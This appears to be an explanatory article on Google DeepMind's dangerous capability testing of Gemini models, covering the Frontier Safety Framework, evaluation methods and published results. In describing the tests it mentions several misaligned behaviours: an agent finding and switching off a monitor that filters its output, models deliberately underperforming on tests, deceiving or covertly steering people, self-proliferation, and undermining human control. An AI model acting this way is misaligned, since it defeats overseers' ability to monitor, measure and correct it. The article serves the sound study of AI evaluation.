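# Google DeepMind's dangerous capability findings for Gemini models

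## How Google DeepMind tests Gemini for dangerous capabilities

Gemini is the family of AI models that Google and its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, have released since December 2023. Since March 2024, the laboratory has published tests of whether these models could help someone cause severe harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could themselves escape human control. Three models crossed warning thresholds in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. In October 2026, Google wrote that it could no longer rule out that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached some of the levels it treats as critical. What these statements mean depends on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), a set of rules Google wrote for itself, and on a handful of testing methods.

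### Ability and refusal

A dangerous capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In the more familiar kind of safety test, evaluators send the model harmful requests and count how often it refuses. But a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still have the knowledge to answer them. Someone could get at that knowledge by finding a phrasing that gets around the refusals (a "jailbreak"), or by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and training the refusals away.

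Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the current edition, defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model is below a CCL. Evaluators in this field usually test models with safeguards off or weakened, although Google's framework does not explicitly require this. Refusal rates matter later, when Google judges how well its safeguards work.

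### From threat model to release

Google DeepMind starts with a threat model, which describes who could do severe harm with an AI model, how they could do it, and what hinders them today. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives a fairly full description of the threat model for cyberattacks. Staff took more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous fifteen years and broke each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. For each attack, they asked one or two experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, they used published literature, case studies and expert surveys to estimate harm, and Google calls these estimates highly uncertain. Google did not attempt numerical estimates for automated AI research, which has no past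 incidents to study.

Out of the threat model comes the CCL, the minimal set of abilities that a model would need to play its part in the harm. Version 3.1 contains five:

- CBRN uplift level 1: the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- Cyber uplift level 1: the model gives that much help with high-impact cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation level 1, which Google labels exploratory: the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, again with severe harm as the likely result.
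- Machine learning R&D acceleration level 1: use of the model has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.
- Machine learning R&D automation level 1: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

None of the five definitions includes a number, so Google can't determine from a test score alone whether a model meets any of them. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

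The tests themselves are called early warning evaluations, and they target the scenarios in the threat model. An alert threshold is a test result set somewhat below the CCL. A model that reaches it may reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so the gap must be wide enough to cover the progress made in between. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.1, which has no such schedule, Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model's abilities have risen materially and the rise could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

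When a model crosses an alert threshold, experts at Google, and outside experts where needed, estimate how close the model is to the CCL. Google then draws up a response plan. Most plans consist of mitigations: security measures that protect the weights from theft, and deployment measures such as safety training, monitoring, account bans and user identity checks. If the experts find that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead include a new alert threshold. Changing the threshold is reasonable when a test has become too easy to be informative, but outsiders can't tell whether Google changed it for that reason or for convenience unless Google publishes its reasons.

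Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that, under its early framework, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests, if a model reached the thresholds before suitable mitigations were ready. The matching passages of versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold, though both versions still require internal approval before a model at a CCL goes to outside users.

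That approval is the last step. Google considers a model that reaches none of the levels an acceptable risk. If a model reaches a CCL, Google assesses the risk that remains after mitigation and supports the assessment with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is now acceptably low. For misuse risks, Google may also consider what other companies already offer. If a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, Google treats the added risk from its own release as likely low. Google can therefore still release a model that reaches a CCL, but it needs a stronger argument for doing so. For the two CCLs on AI research, the review also covers high-risk use inside the company, because a model that automates research could do damage there without being released.

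### How an alert can go off below the critical level

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory worries about ransomware attacks on hospitals. It sets its CCL at the point where a model could enable a small criminal gang to carry out such an attack from start to finish. It then writes twenty exercises, each testing a separate skill. The laboratory believes a model would have to be able to solve nearly all twenty to manage a whole attack, so it sets the alert at twelve to leave a safety margin. A new model solves fourteen, which triggers the alert.

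The experts now read the logs. The model writes malicious programs well, but it sets off the simulated hospital's alarms within minutes every time and never gets past the second stage of a complete attack. The gang would still need a skilled hacker for the expensive part of the job. The experts conclude that the model has met the alert threshold but has not reached the CCL.

Suppose the logs are less clear. Half the failures came from a tool that crashed, and nobody had time to build the complete attack, so the experts have not shown whether the model can carry it out. Google calls this status "cannot rule out being at the CCL". Its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models, and when the evidence is inconclusive, it applies mitigations as though the model might be at the CCL. The status depends on the evidence as well as the model, so a better test can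 remove it even if the model's capabilities haven't changed.

The phrase "cannot rule out" is also part of the definition of one of the framework's levels. That level, included since version 2.0, covers situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use the facts of its own deployment) combined with stealth. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

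### Uplift, captured flags and elicitation

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model. Google measures it against a baseline without generative AI, usually the same person with a web browser. For Gemini 3 Pro, experts worked through detailed weapons scenarios stage by stage. At each stage, they had a summary of what the internet alone would yield and tried to get more from the model. An accurate answer that alarms a lay reader can still provide almost no uplift if a search engine returns the same information.

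A randomised trial comes closer to a direct measurement. Panoplia Laboratories ran one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and partly funded. It compared novices who had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet, on physical laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. Such trials take time, and when Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it had only preliminary results from the previous generation of models. Most of the evidence in Gemini reports therefore comes from quicker substitutes, which Google says are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm".

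In cybersecurity, the main substitute is the capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise from hacking competitions. Evaluators build a simulated system and hide a piece of text, the flag, inside it. The model gets tools and succeeds if it retrieves the flag. Gemini 3 Pro's tools let it run system commands and Python scripts and search the web. Google ran each challenge 10 to 200 times, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted it as solved if the model succeeded at least once.

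Under that scoring rule, more attempts make a solved challenge more likely. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2 per cent, ten attempts give about an 18 per cent chance of a solved challenge and two hundred give about 98 per cent. A solved challenge therefore shows what a model can do at its best, but is weak evidence that it can do so reliably. The rule is mostly right for a risk assessment, since an attacker can also try again, although a failed attempt on a real network may alert the defenders. Two models' scores are comparable only if they had similar numbers of attempts. A captured flag also doesn't show how the model obtained it, so experts read the transcripts for shortcuts that the designers didn't intend.

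Repeated attempts are one form of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Others are better prompts, more computing time per answer, and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan, use tools and correct its mistakes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of companies' rules by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists the aim of not underestimating a model in testing as one of those elements. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and this can't be detected from the score. Google accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than it puts into measuring them, so it concludes that its tests must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it expects nobody to try much harder than it does. In that area, it may also use its own experience of how much its models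 speed up the work.

A model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose. The CBRN chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a subsection on this.

### Who tests and who decides

Google's own teams run the core evaluations. Outside specialists also test the models. Google selects them for their expertise, and they choose their own methods. For Gemini 3 Pro, they covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, deception and sabotage of AI research. They tested an earlier version of the model, and Google judged that the final one was not materially more capable. Google compared their findings with its own and considered them when deciding whether the model had reached a CCL.

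The company makes the decision internally. In version 2.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) assigned the review and approval of response plans to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk welcomed the update overall but called its new governance section thin and objected to the continued reliance on internal judgement. The section is indeed a single paragraph, and the framework gives no outside body a veto over a release.

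### Four versions of the rules

Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It covered four risk domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described these risks as beyond the reach of existing models and aimed to have the framework fully working by early 2025. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, widened biosecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, dropped autonomy as a separate domain and added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

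Version 3.0 followed on 22 September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced harmful manipulation as a new domain and "sharpened" definitions of the existing levels, which for CBRN and cyber are now based on expected harm at severe scale. Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, merged misalignment with machine learning R&D and added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Because the definitions changed, "CCL not reached" can refer to different criteria in a report from early 2025 and one from 2026.

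### Where the results appear

Google publishes its findings in three main kinds of document, including model cards and technical reports. Model cards are short. The card for Gemini 4 Argon is 14 pages long, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. It covers training data and hardware, availability, benchmark scores, intended uses and known limitations, and summarizes the frontier safety assessment. A technical report is a longer paper on how a model or a generation of models works and performs. Dangerous capability tests are one part of its safety chapter.

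The separate safety report is the newest of the three and the most useful for checking a conclusion. Google DeepMind says on its website that these reports contain the full results and that the cards summarise them. The Argon report is 217 pages long. It includes threat models and CCL assessments for each domain, descriptions of elicitation and outside testing, and a chapter on how well the safeguards withstand attacks.

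The table gives the month each model first became available, in some cases as a preview or to a restricted group, and the version of the framework in force at the time. Argon went first to trusted cyber defenders, on 30 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

| Model | First available | Framework in force |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | None |
| Gemini 1.5 | February 2024 | None |
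| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 3.1 |

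## Gemini 1.0: the evaluations published in March 2024

Google DeepMind published its first detailed dangerous capability tests in March 2024, two months before the first version of its framework. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) tested Gemini 1.0 in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (an AI system's ability to gain resources and keep itself running without human help) and self-reasoning (its ability to reason about and change the software around it). The researchers found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities but flagged some early warning signs.

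The team ran the tests in January 2024, a month after Google launched Gemini 1.0. Google had no CCLs or alert thresholds yet, so a high score would not have required it to act. The paper served equally to try out the evaluation methods and to assess the models.

### The models and their safeguards

The evaluations covered two sizes of Gemini 1.0, Pro and the larger Ultra, in all four areas. Google's summary of the results in its technical report *Gemini* (2023) also lists Gemini Advanced, the chatbot built on Ultra, among the systems tested on the hacking challenges.

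The tests used finished models with some of their safeguards on. Google had trained Ultra to respond safely to about twenty types of harmful request, using written examples and human ratings. Gemini Advanced also had safety filters around the model. Refusals could therefore have lowered some scores. This doesn't seem to have mattered much for the deception tests, since the team recalled no trouble getting the models to lie.

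The March paper did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which Google tested separately. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, experts judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions in each field, considering, for instance, how useful an answer would be to a non-expert. For chemical risks, Google used more than 360 closed-ended questions about the hazards of chemicals. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm, though none of these tests measured uplift, which is how much access to a model increases someone's ability to cause harm.

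### Persuasion and deception

In the persuasion tests, paid participants chatted one to one with a Gemini model instructed to influence them. In her talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the paper's lead author, Mary Phuong, described four aspects of persuasion that the team wanted to separate.

In "Charm Offensive", the model tried to make a good impression and win the participant's trust, and the participant rated it afterwards. In "Hidden Agenda", the model held what looked like an ordinary conversation while covertly steering the participant towards an action such as clicking a suspicious link or running code. In "Web of Lies", the model had to make the participant believe something false and keep the story consistent under questioning. In "Money Talks", the model openly argued that the participant should give bonus money from the study to charity,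 against their own interest.

Google called the overall results mixed. Pro and Ultra deceived or influenced participants in some cases, which makes persuasion one of the clearer early warning signs in the paper. The danger is harder to judge, because participants in a paid study have little reason to suspect that a link is harmful, and only a few pounds of bonus money were at stake. The experimenters also chose the target and the goal. In a real campaign, whether an AI system or a person runs it, much of the difficulty may lie in deciding whom to influence and what to ask of them. The tests are more informative about online fraud, which may take only a short conversation with a stranger, than about election interference or recruitment to a violent movement.

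### Cybersecurity

The capture-the-flag challenges came in three tiers. The easiest was InterCode-CTF, a public benchmark of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. The team used 81 of them. Google DeepMind built the middle tier itself. Its 13 challenges cover flaws in web applications, ready-made exploits, databases, password cracking and ways of gaining administrator rights on a Linux machine. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, includes them in *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. The hardest tier came from Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals.

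The model used a command line without human help. Inspect Evals specifies ten runs per challenge for the in-house set, with the usual rule that one successful run counts as solving the challenge.

Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 InterCode-CTF challenges, or 30 per cent. According to Google's summary, Ultra and Gemini Advanced could solve various entry-level challenges that needed one or two tactical steps, but every model struggled with longer exploration of a system and with planning. A real intrusion takes a long sequence of steps in an unfamiliar network, so an agent that can perform each step separately may still fail to complete one.

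The team also tested whether the models could find flaws by reading code. In one test, the model had to classify changes to programs as security fixes or not. An attacker could use that ability to spot a newly repaired flaw and exploit it on machines that had not yet installed the fix. In the other, the model had to classify single functions as vulnerable or not from their source code. Accuracy was "notably low" on both. A high or low score on the second test is a poor guide to real ability, because whether a function is safe often depends on what the rest of the program passes to it.

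### Self-proliferation and the milestone method

The self-proliferation evaluations tested whether an AI agent could establish itself in the world and support itself financially. An agent here is a model with software that lets it run commands and browse the web as text. Inspect Evals reproduces ten of the tasks, including setting up an email account, installing a language model on a server, creating a Bitcoin wallet and tracking an employee. In "Build product", the agent had to make something people would pay for. In "Celebrity endorsement", it had to edit a podcast so that a famous person appeared to ask for donations. Phuong called this perhaps one of the less likely threats the team studied.

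Agents based on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding at most of these tasks. But "not close" is difficult to put a number on. If an agent fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate might be one in a million or one in twenty. The team therefore cut each task into milestones. They started the agent several times at the beginning of each milestone, with a human-written solution standing in for the earlier work, and recorded how often it got through. If a task can only be done by passing every milestone in order, the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step:

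P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | all earlier milestones)

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) recounts the results of one task, "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Pro and Ultra both failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues began with a uniform prior for each milestone, treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any run. After ten failures in ten runs, the average estimate for one milestone is 1/12. For the whole task it is (1/12)⁴, or about 1 in 21,000. Phuong and colleagues reported a more cautious figure, the upper end of a 97.5 per cent credible interval, which was below 1 in 2,700.

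Dividing the task into milestones makes the estimate much more precise. With the same prior, ten failures at the complete task would leave an upper bound of about 28 per cent, and lowering it to 1 in 2,700 would take almost 10,000 failed complete runs. The team had only forty short runs for each model. Most of the gain comes from assuming that success rates multiply. This assumption also makes the estimate depend on how many milestones the task is divided into. With ten failures at each milestone, the average estimate would be 1 in 144 for two milestones and 1 in 21,000 for four, although the agent has not succeeded at anything in either case.

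Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten easier tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and measured the true success rate on each from 100 complete runs. When they counted a run as successful only if it passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the estimates were good, with only one true rate outside its interval. When they counted any run that ended with the right answer, seven of the ten true rates fell outside, and the method consistently underestimated the success rate. On one task, a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestone estimate was 39 per cent, but agents reached the right answer in 79 per cent of runs, often without submitting each intermediate result as expected.

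This happens because agents find routes the designers didn't prescribe. In "Build product", the agent was supposed to sign up for an online recipe service before installing web software, but nothing prevented it from doing these in the other order. The Bitcoin wallet task suits the method much better, since it is hard to see how an agent could generate an address before creating a wallet, or create a wallet before downloading the software.

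A twofold error would hardly matter for a bound of 1 in 2,700, but the error may be larger where success is rare. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was 0.1 per cent, while agents produced the right final answer in 3 per cent of runs. That is only three runs, and part of the gap came from restarting the agent from its own poor earlier work. With a human-written starting point instead, as in Google DeepMind's tests, the estimate rose about fortyfold, to 4.3 per cent.

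### From one attempt to many

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one attempt at the whole task. Someone who wanted an AI agent to spread would presumably let it try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make while the total risk stayed below 1 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence.

Their calculation assumes the highest success rate compatible with the failures, which is 8.8 per cent per milestone. At that rate, the agent would fail forty runs in a row only 2.5 per cent of the time, because 0.912⁴⁰ is about 0.025. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the chance of this stays below 1 per cent for up to 185 attempts, where one attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent instead keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in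 total, and the limit falls to ten attempts.

For many self-proliferation tasks, the second case is closer to reality, because an agent that has opened an email account still has it after failing to install a model. A program that can run all day could make far more than ten attempts. Forty failures therefore give little reassurance about an agent that someone leaves running, though they don't show that Gemini 1.0 was dangerous, since its true success rates may have been far below 8.8 per cent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that Phuong and colleagues never claimed a guarantee for repeated attempts. Their own figures also assume that success from a prepared starting point is at least as likely as success from wherever a real agent would end up, and the tests don't check this.

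### Measuring help in bits

When an agent made no progress at a milestone, the team had a human expert help it. At each step, they sampled several possible actions from the model, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by their probability under the model. The expert went down the list and picked the first action that would make progress. An action further down the list counted as more help, with the action at position *i* counting as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

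Suppose a task has four steps and the expert picks the actions at positions 1, 3, 1 and 2. The help amounts to 1, 3.6, 1 and 2.6 bits, or about 8.2 bits in total. The agent's estimated chance of completing the task alone is therefore 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1 in 288. If the expert found nothing useful, the team took a complete human-written solution and calculated how likely the model was to produce exactly those actions. That estimate can be far too low, because it counts only one way to complete the task.

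Phuong hoped the bit count would fall gradually as models improved, so that the trend could be extrapolated to predict when a model would first succeed. A pass-or-fail score can't be used this way because it stays at zero until a model succeeds.

However, the method is badly wrong as an estimate of probability. The formula adds one bit for a step even when the model's top choice is correct, which halves the estimated chance of success. Ten trivial steps would reduce the estimate to 1 in 1,024, even for an agent that almost never gets them wrong. Højmark and colleagues found that the method underestimated the true success rate on all their tasks. When agents only had to keep doubling a number, they succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the method estimated 0.4 per cent.

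The bit count could still be useful for comparing successive models on an unchanged task, because the trivial steps add about the same number of bits for each model. The comparison would also require the same expert, or at least one who judges progress the same way.

### Self-reasoning

The self-reasoning tests gave the agent an ordinary task that it could complete only by noticing something about its own situation. In Phuong's example, the agent was asked to write an angry email containing a swear word, but a monitoring program blocked its output whenever it swore. To succeed, the agent had to work out that something was filtering its output, find the program and switch it off.

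Such a test gives the model a reason to escape supervision and measures whether it can, not whether it would try to without being given a reason. Without hints, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra generally failed to notice that they could change the software around them. With a hint, the test measures ordinary computer skills, so the result without hints is more relevant to loss of control. That result is also more sensitive to prompting, since a few words about the agent's surroundings might be enough of a hint.

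### What the forecasters expected

The team commissioned eight professional forecasters to predict when AI models would reach high levels of these capabilities. Phuong said in her talk that the exercise took place in late 2023 and that the expected dates for some critical levels were 2025 or 2027.

The first of these years has passed, and the forecast of rapid progress was right in cybersecurity. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the best models of 2023 at apprentice level, able to do tasks that need less than a year of experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that usually need more than ten years of experience. The best models' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent.

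Whether any model reached a "critical" level in 2025 depends on whose definition is used. In its reports from that year, Google recorded warnings and, for cybersecurity, a faster schedule of testing and mitigation, but it did not confirm that any model had reached a critical capability level (CCL). The forecasters also made their predictions before Google had published any CCLs. Their predictions for 2027 are still unresolved.

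### How hard the team had tried

The strength of the paper's finding of "no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities" depends on how thoroughly the evaluators looked for them. The best-known challenge to its cyber scores came nine months later, when Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that simple techniques brought OpenAI models to 95 per cent on InterCode-CTF, where Gemini 1.0 had reached 30 per cent. Their agent wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through, had common hacking tools already installed and could see everything it had tried before.

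| Model and agent | Attempts per challenge | Solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4, basic agent | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4, basic agent | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o with o1-preview as planner, improved agent | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o's results show how much the agent matters. The model went from solving 26 challenges to solving 81 with help from a stronger planner, but when the team later let GPT-4o do the planning itself, they found that the stronger planner had accounted for only two of the 81. In some of the early failures, agents had found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it, which happened often.

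Gemini 1.0 would not necessarily have scored 95 per cent, since GPT-4o and o1-preview were different, newer models. Turtayev and colleagues also suspected that the OpenAI models had seen parts of the benchmark in training, because an agent that got stuck would sometimes guess the flag of another challenge. When they asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those challenges needed only a turn or two, which may just mean that they were easy. The team could not determine whether the models had seen the benchmark in training.

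Evidence from Google also suggests that testers' effort can greatly affect scores, and it doesn't rely on comparing different companies' models. Turtayev and colleagues recount that Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, raised scores on one part of a hacking benchmark by Meta from 5 to 100 per cent through better agent design. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong said that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had improved Google DeepMind's own results by about another 30 per cent. That was more than the gain of about 20 per cent on most tests between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so for a short time the testers' effort affected scores more than the choice of model did.

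To deal with this, METR (2024) recommended in guidelines from the same month as the paper that evaluators do some basic elicitation, look at the remaining failures and ask which ones a little more work would fix. For example, an agent running out of turns is a fixable problem, but an inability to keep track of a long attack probably isn't.

By that standard, the paper's overall conclusion is more reliable than its scores. The score of 24 out of 81 very likely understates what Gemini 1.0 could do with short hacking exercises. But the failures that mattered most for severe harm were in long-range planning, and in late 2023 the best models from any company still failed more than 95 per cent of hour-long software tasks. Better prompts probably would not have turned Gemini 1.0 into an agent that could break into a well-defended company or support itself online. Phuong herself said that the tests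 were "definitely not at the threshold" where drastic action would be justified, so a model could have passed many of them and still have been far from dangerous.

### Which tests survived

Of these evaluations, the capture-the-flag challenges stayed in use the longest. Their three tiers became what Google later called its autonomous cyber offence suite. By 2025, newer Gemini models had solved nearly all of the easier challenges, so Google needed harder exercises to assess new models.

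Google later changed its approach to the other three areas. By the time of the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it was assessing models for CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D and deceptive alignment. It had dropped self-proliferation as a separate area, along with the first framework's autonomy domain, although the tests for automated AI research are a natural successor to the self-proliferation tasks on training models and reproducing research. Deceptive alignment took up the concern behind the self-reasoning tests, and Google wrote new challenges for it on situational awareness and stealth. Persuasion returned later as harmful manipulation, and Google ran a new study with human participants for Gemini 3 Pro.

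## Gemini 1.5 and 2.0: the first year of the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025. Google released dangerous capability results for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about the time the framework came out. It published very few such results for Gemini 2.0, which followed in December 2024, until the next generation was already available.

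### The testing schedule in version 1.0

In the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google said it was "aiming" to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the rule of thumb that training compute grows with the product of model size and data, since compute grows about sixfold when both grow 2.45 times.

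The same intervals determined how early an alert had to go off. Google wanted tests that it was confident would trigger an alert before a model came within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of a CCL. Otherwise, a model could reach the CCL without anyone noticing.

Version 1.0 had seven CCLs:

- Autonomy: the model can acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware.
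- Biosecurity: it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, or (a separate level) help an expert develop a new one.
- Cybersecurity: it can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, or enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe ones.
- Machine learning R&D: it can significantly accelerate AI research, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress, or automate the whole process at a fraction of the labour cost.

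Google counted any ability a model could gain from reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning or scaffolding, so testing the model without either would not have been enough.

Version 1.0 did not commit Google to publishing the results, so Google could keep to its testing schedule without outsiders being able to tell. Google was only "exploring" how to alert outside bodies when a model met a threshold. According to Fortune (2025), Google separately promised at an AI summit in Seoul the same month to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments and their outcomes.

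### Gemini 1.5 Pro beside Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google first made Gemini 1.5 Pro available in February 2024 and included its results in a revised technical report that spring. According to *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Google tested the model on self-proliferation, hacking, finding vulnerabilities in code, CBRN knowledge and persuasion. These were largely the tests it had used on Gemini 1.0, and Google had not designed them around the seven CCLs. The list does not include self-reasoning, one of the four areas in the March 2024 paper.

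Google ran these tests on Pro but not on the smaller 1.5 Flash. Skipping Flash was reasonable because Google considered it about as capable as 1.0 Ultra, which it had already tested.

The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind published both models' hacking scores in *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report on a family of smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

| Capture-the-flag challenges | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
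|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (easy) | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google DeepMind's own (medium) | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack The Box (hard) | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the easy tier, where the success rate rose from 37 to 82 per cent. Better testing may explain some of it. In the March paper, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 easy challenges, and here Ultra solved more challenges from a smaller set, so Google must have changed something besides the set, such as the agent or the number of attempts. If it gave 1.5 Pro a better agent than Ultra, the table overstates the difference between the models.

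Scores on self-proliferation tasks also rose. Google divides these tasks into milestones, and according to Mowshowitz, 1.5 Pro passed substantially more of them, 56 per cent overall, including every milestone on some tasks. It still did not complete any task from start to finish. How close it came depends on what the 56 per cent measures. If the model had a 56 per cent chance of passing each milestone, it would complete a four-milestone task in about one attempt in ten. But if the figure is the share of milestones it passed at least once in several tries, its chance of completing a task in a single run could be far lower.

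On the persuasion tests, the model did better than Ultra in "Charm Offensive", where it had to win a participant's trust, but worse in "Web of Lies", "Hidden Agenda" and "Money Talks". Mowshowitz thought that the first test measured something very close to general ability, and he was puzzled by the other three. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model was less able to manipulate people, since different participants, or safety training that made the model more reluctant to deceive, could have changed the results. He also noticed that Google was testing persuasion although its new framework had no threshold for it. Google added one sixteen months later, in version 3.0.

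The tests on CBRN knowledge and code vulnerabilities found nothing worrying. Outside experts had several weeks with a version of 1.5 Pro and could turn its safety features down or off. They found nothing important on CBRN but did find some gains in cyber ability, which Google's report described as marginal. The experts chose their own tests and wrote their own reports, but Google DeepMind decided how severe the findings were. Mowshowitz complained that the results of the red teaming, the outside evaluations and the internal assurance tests were mostly missing, but he called the process robust for a model of this strength.

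The evidence is stronger for some CCLs than for others. A model that can't complete any self-proliferation task is probably well below the autonomy level, and one that solves none of the hard hacking challenges is unlikely to automate attacks. Knowledge questions are weaker evidence of how much a model would help a non-expert with a biological weapon. There was no dedicated test for automated AI research, although the self-proliferation tasks included reproducing a research paper.

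### What Google published about Gemini 2.0

Much less is public about Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available on 5 February 2025, according to the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Security Report* (2025) by Promptfoo, a company that sells security testing. The day before, Google DeepMind announced in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it had implemented the framework in its processes for evaluating models "such as Gemini 2.0". By its own account, it had met the early-2025 target. The announcement contained no scores and no statement on whether Gemini 2.0 had come near a CCL.

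| Event | Date | Months since 2.0 Flash first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash first available | December 2024 | 0 |
| 2.0 Flash generally available | 5 February 2025 | 2 |
| Research paper with cyber results | March 2025 | 3 |
| Model card for 2.0 Flash | 15 April 2025 | 4 |
| Technical report with 2.0 models as a comparison | By 26 June 2025 | 6 |

Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) came out ten weeks after the model became generally available. Google lists evaluations under the framework among the tests it had done but gives no results from them, so readers can't tell from the card whether the model could solve a hacking challenge. The everyday safety results show that, compared with a late version of 1.5 Pro, violations of content rules fell by 1 percentage point on text prompts and rose by 1.5 on images, while the tone of refusals improved by 1.5. Google also reports that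 the model still sounded "preachy" when it refused. Google DeepMind's online *Model cards* index has entries for 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for 2.0 Pro.

The first dangerous capability results for a 2.0 model seem to have appeared in a March 2025 paper by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who introduced the key skills benchmark for cyberattacks. Broader results came with the report on the next generation, *Gemini 2.5*, which was out by 26 June 2025, when Google referred readers to it in the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025). The 2.0 models appear in the report mainly as comparison bars in charts, without a separate verdict for each CCL.

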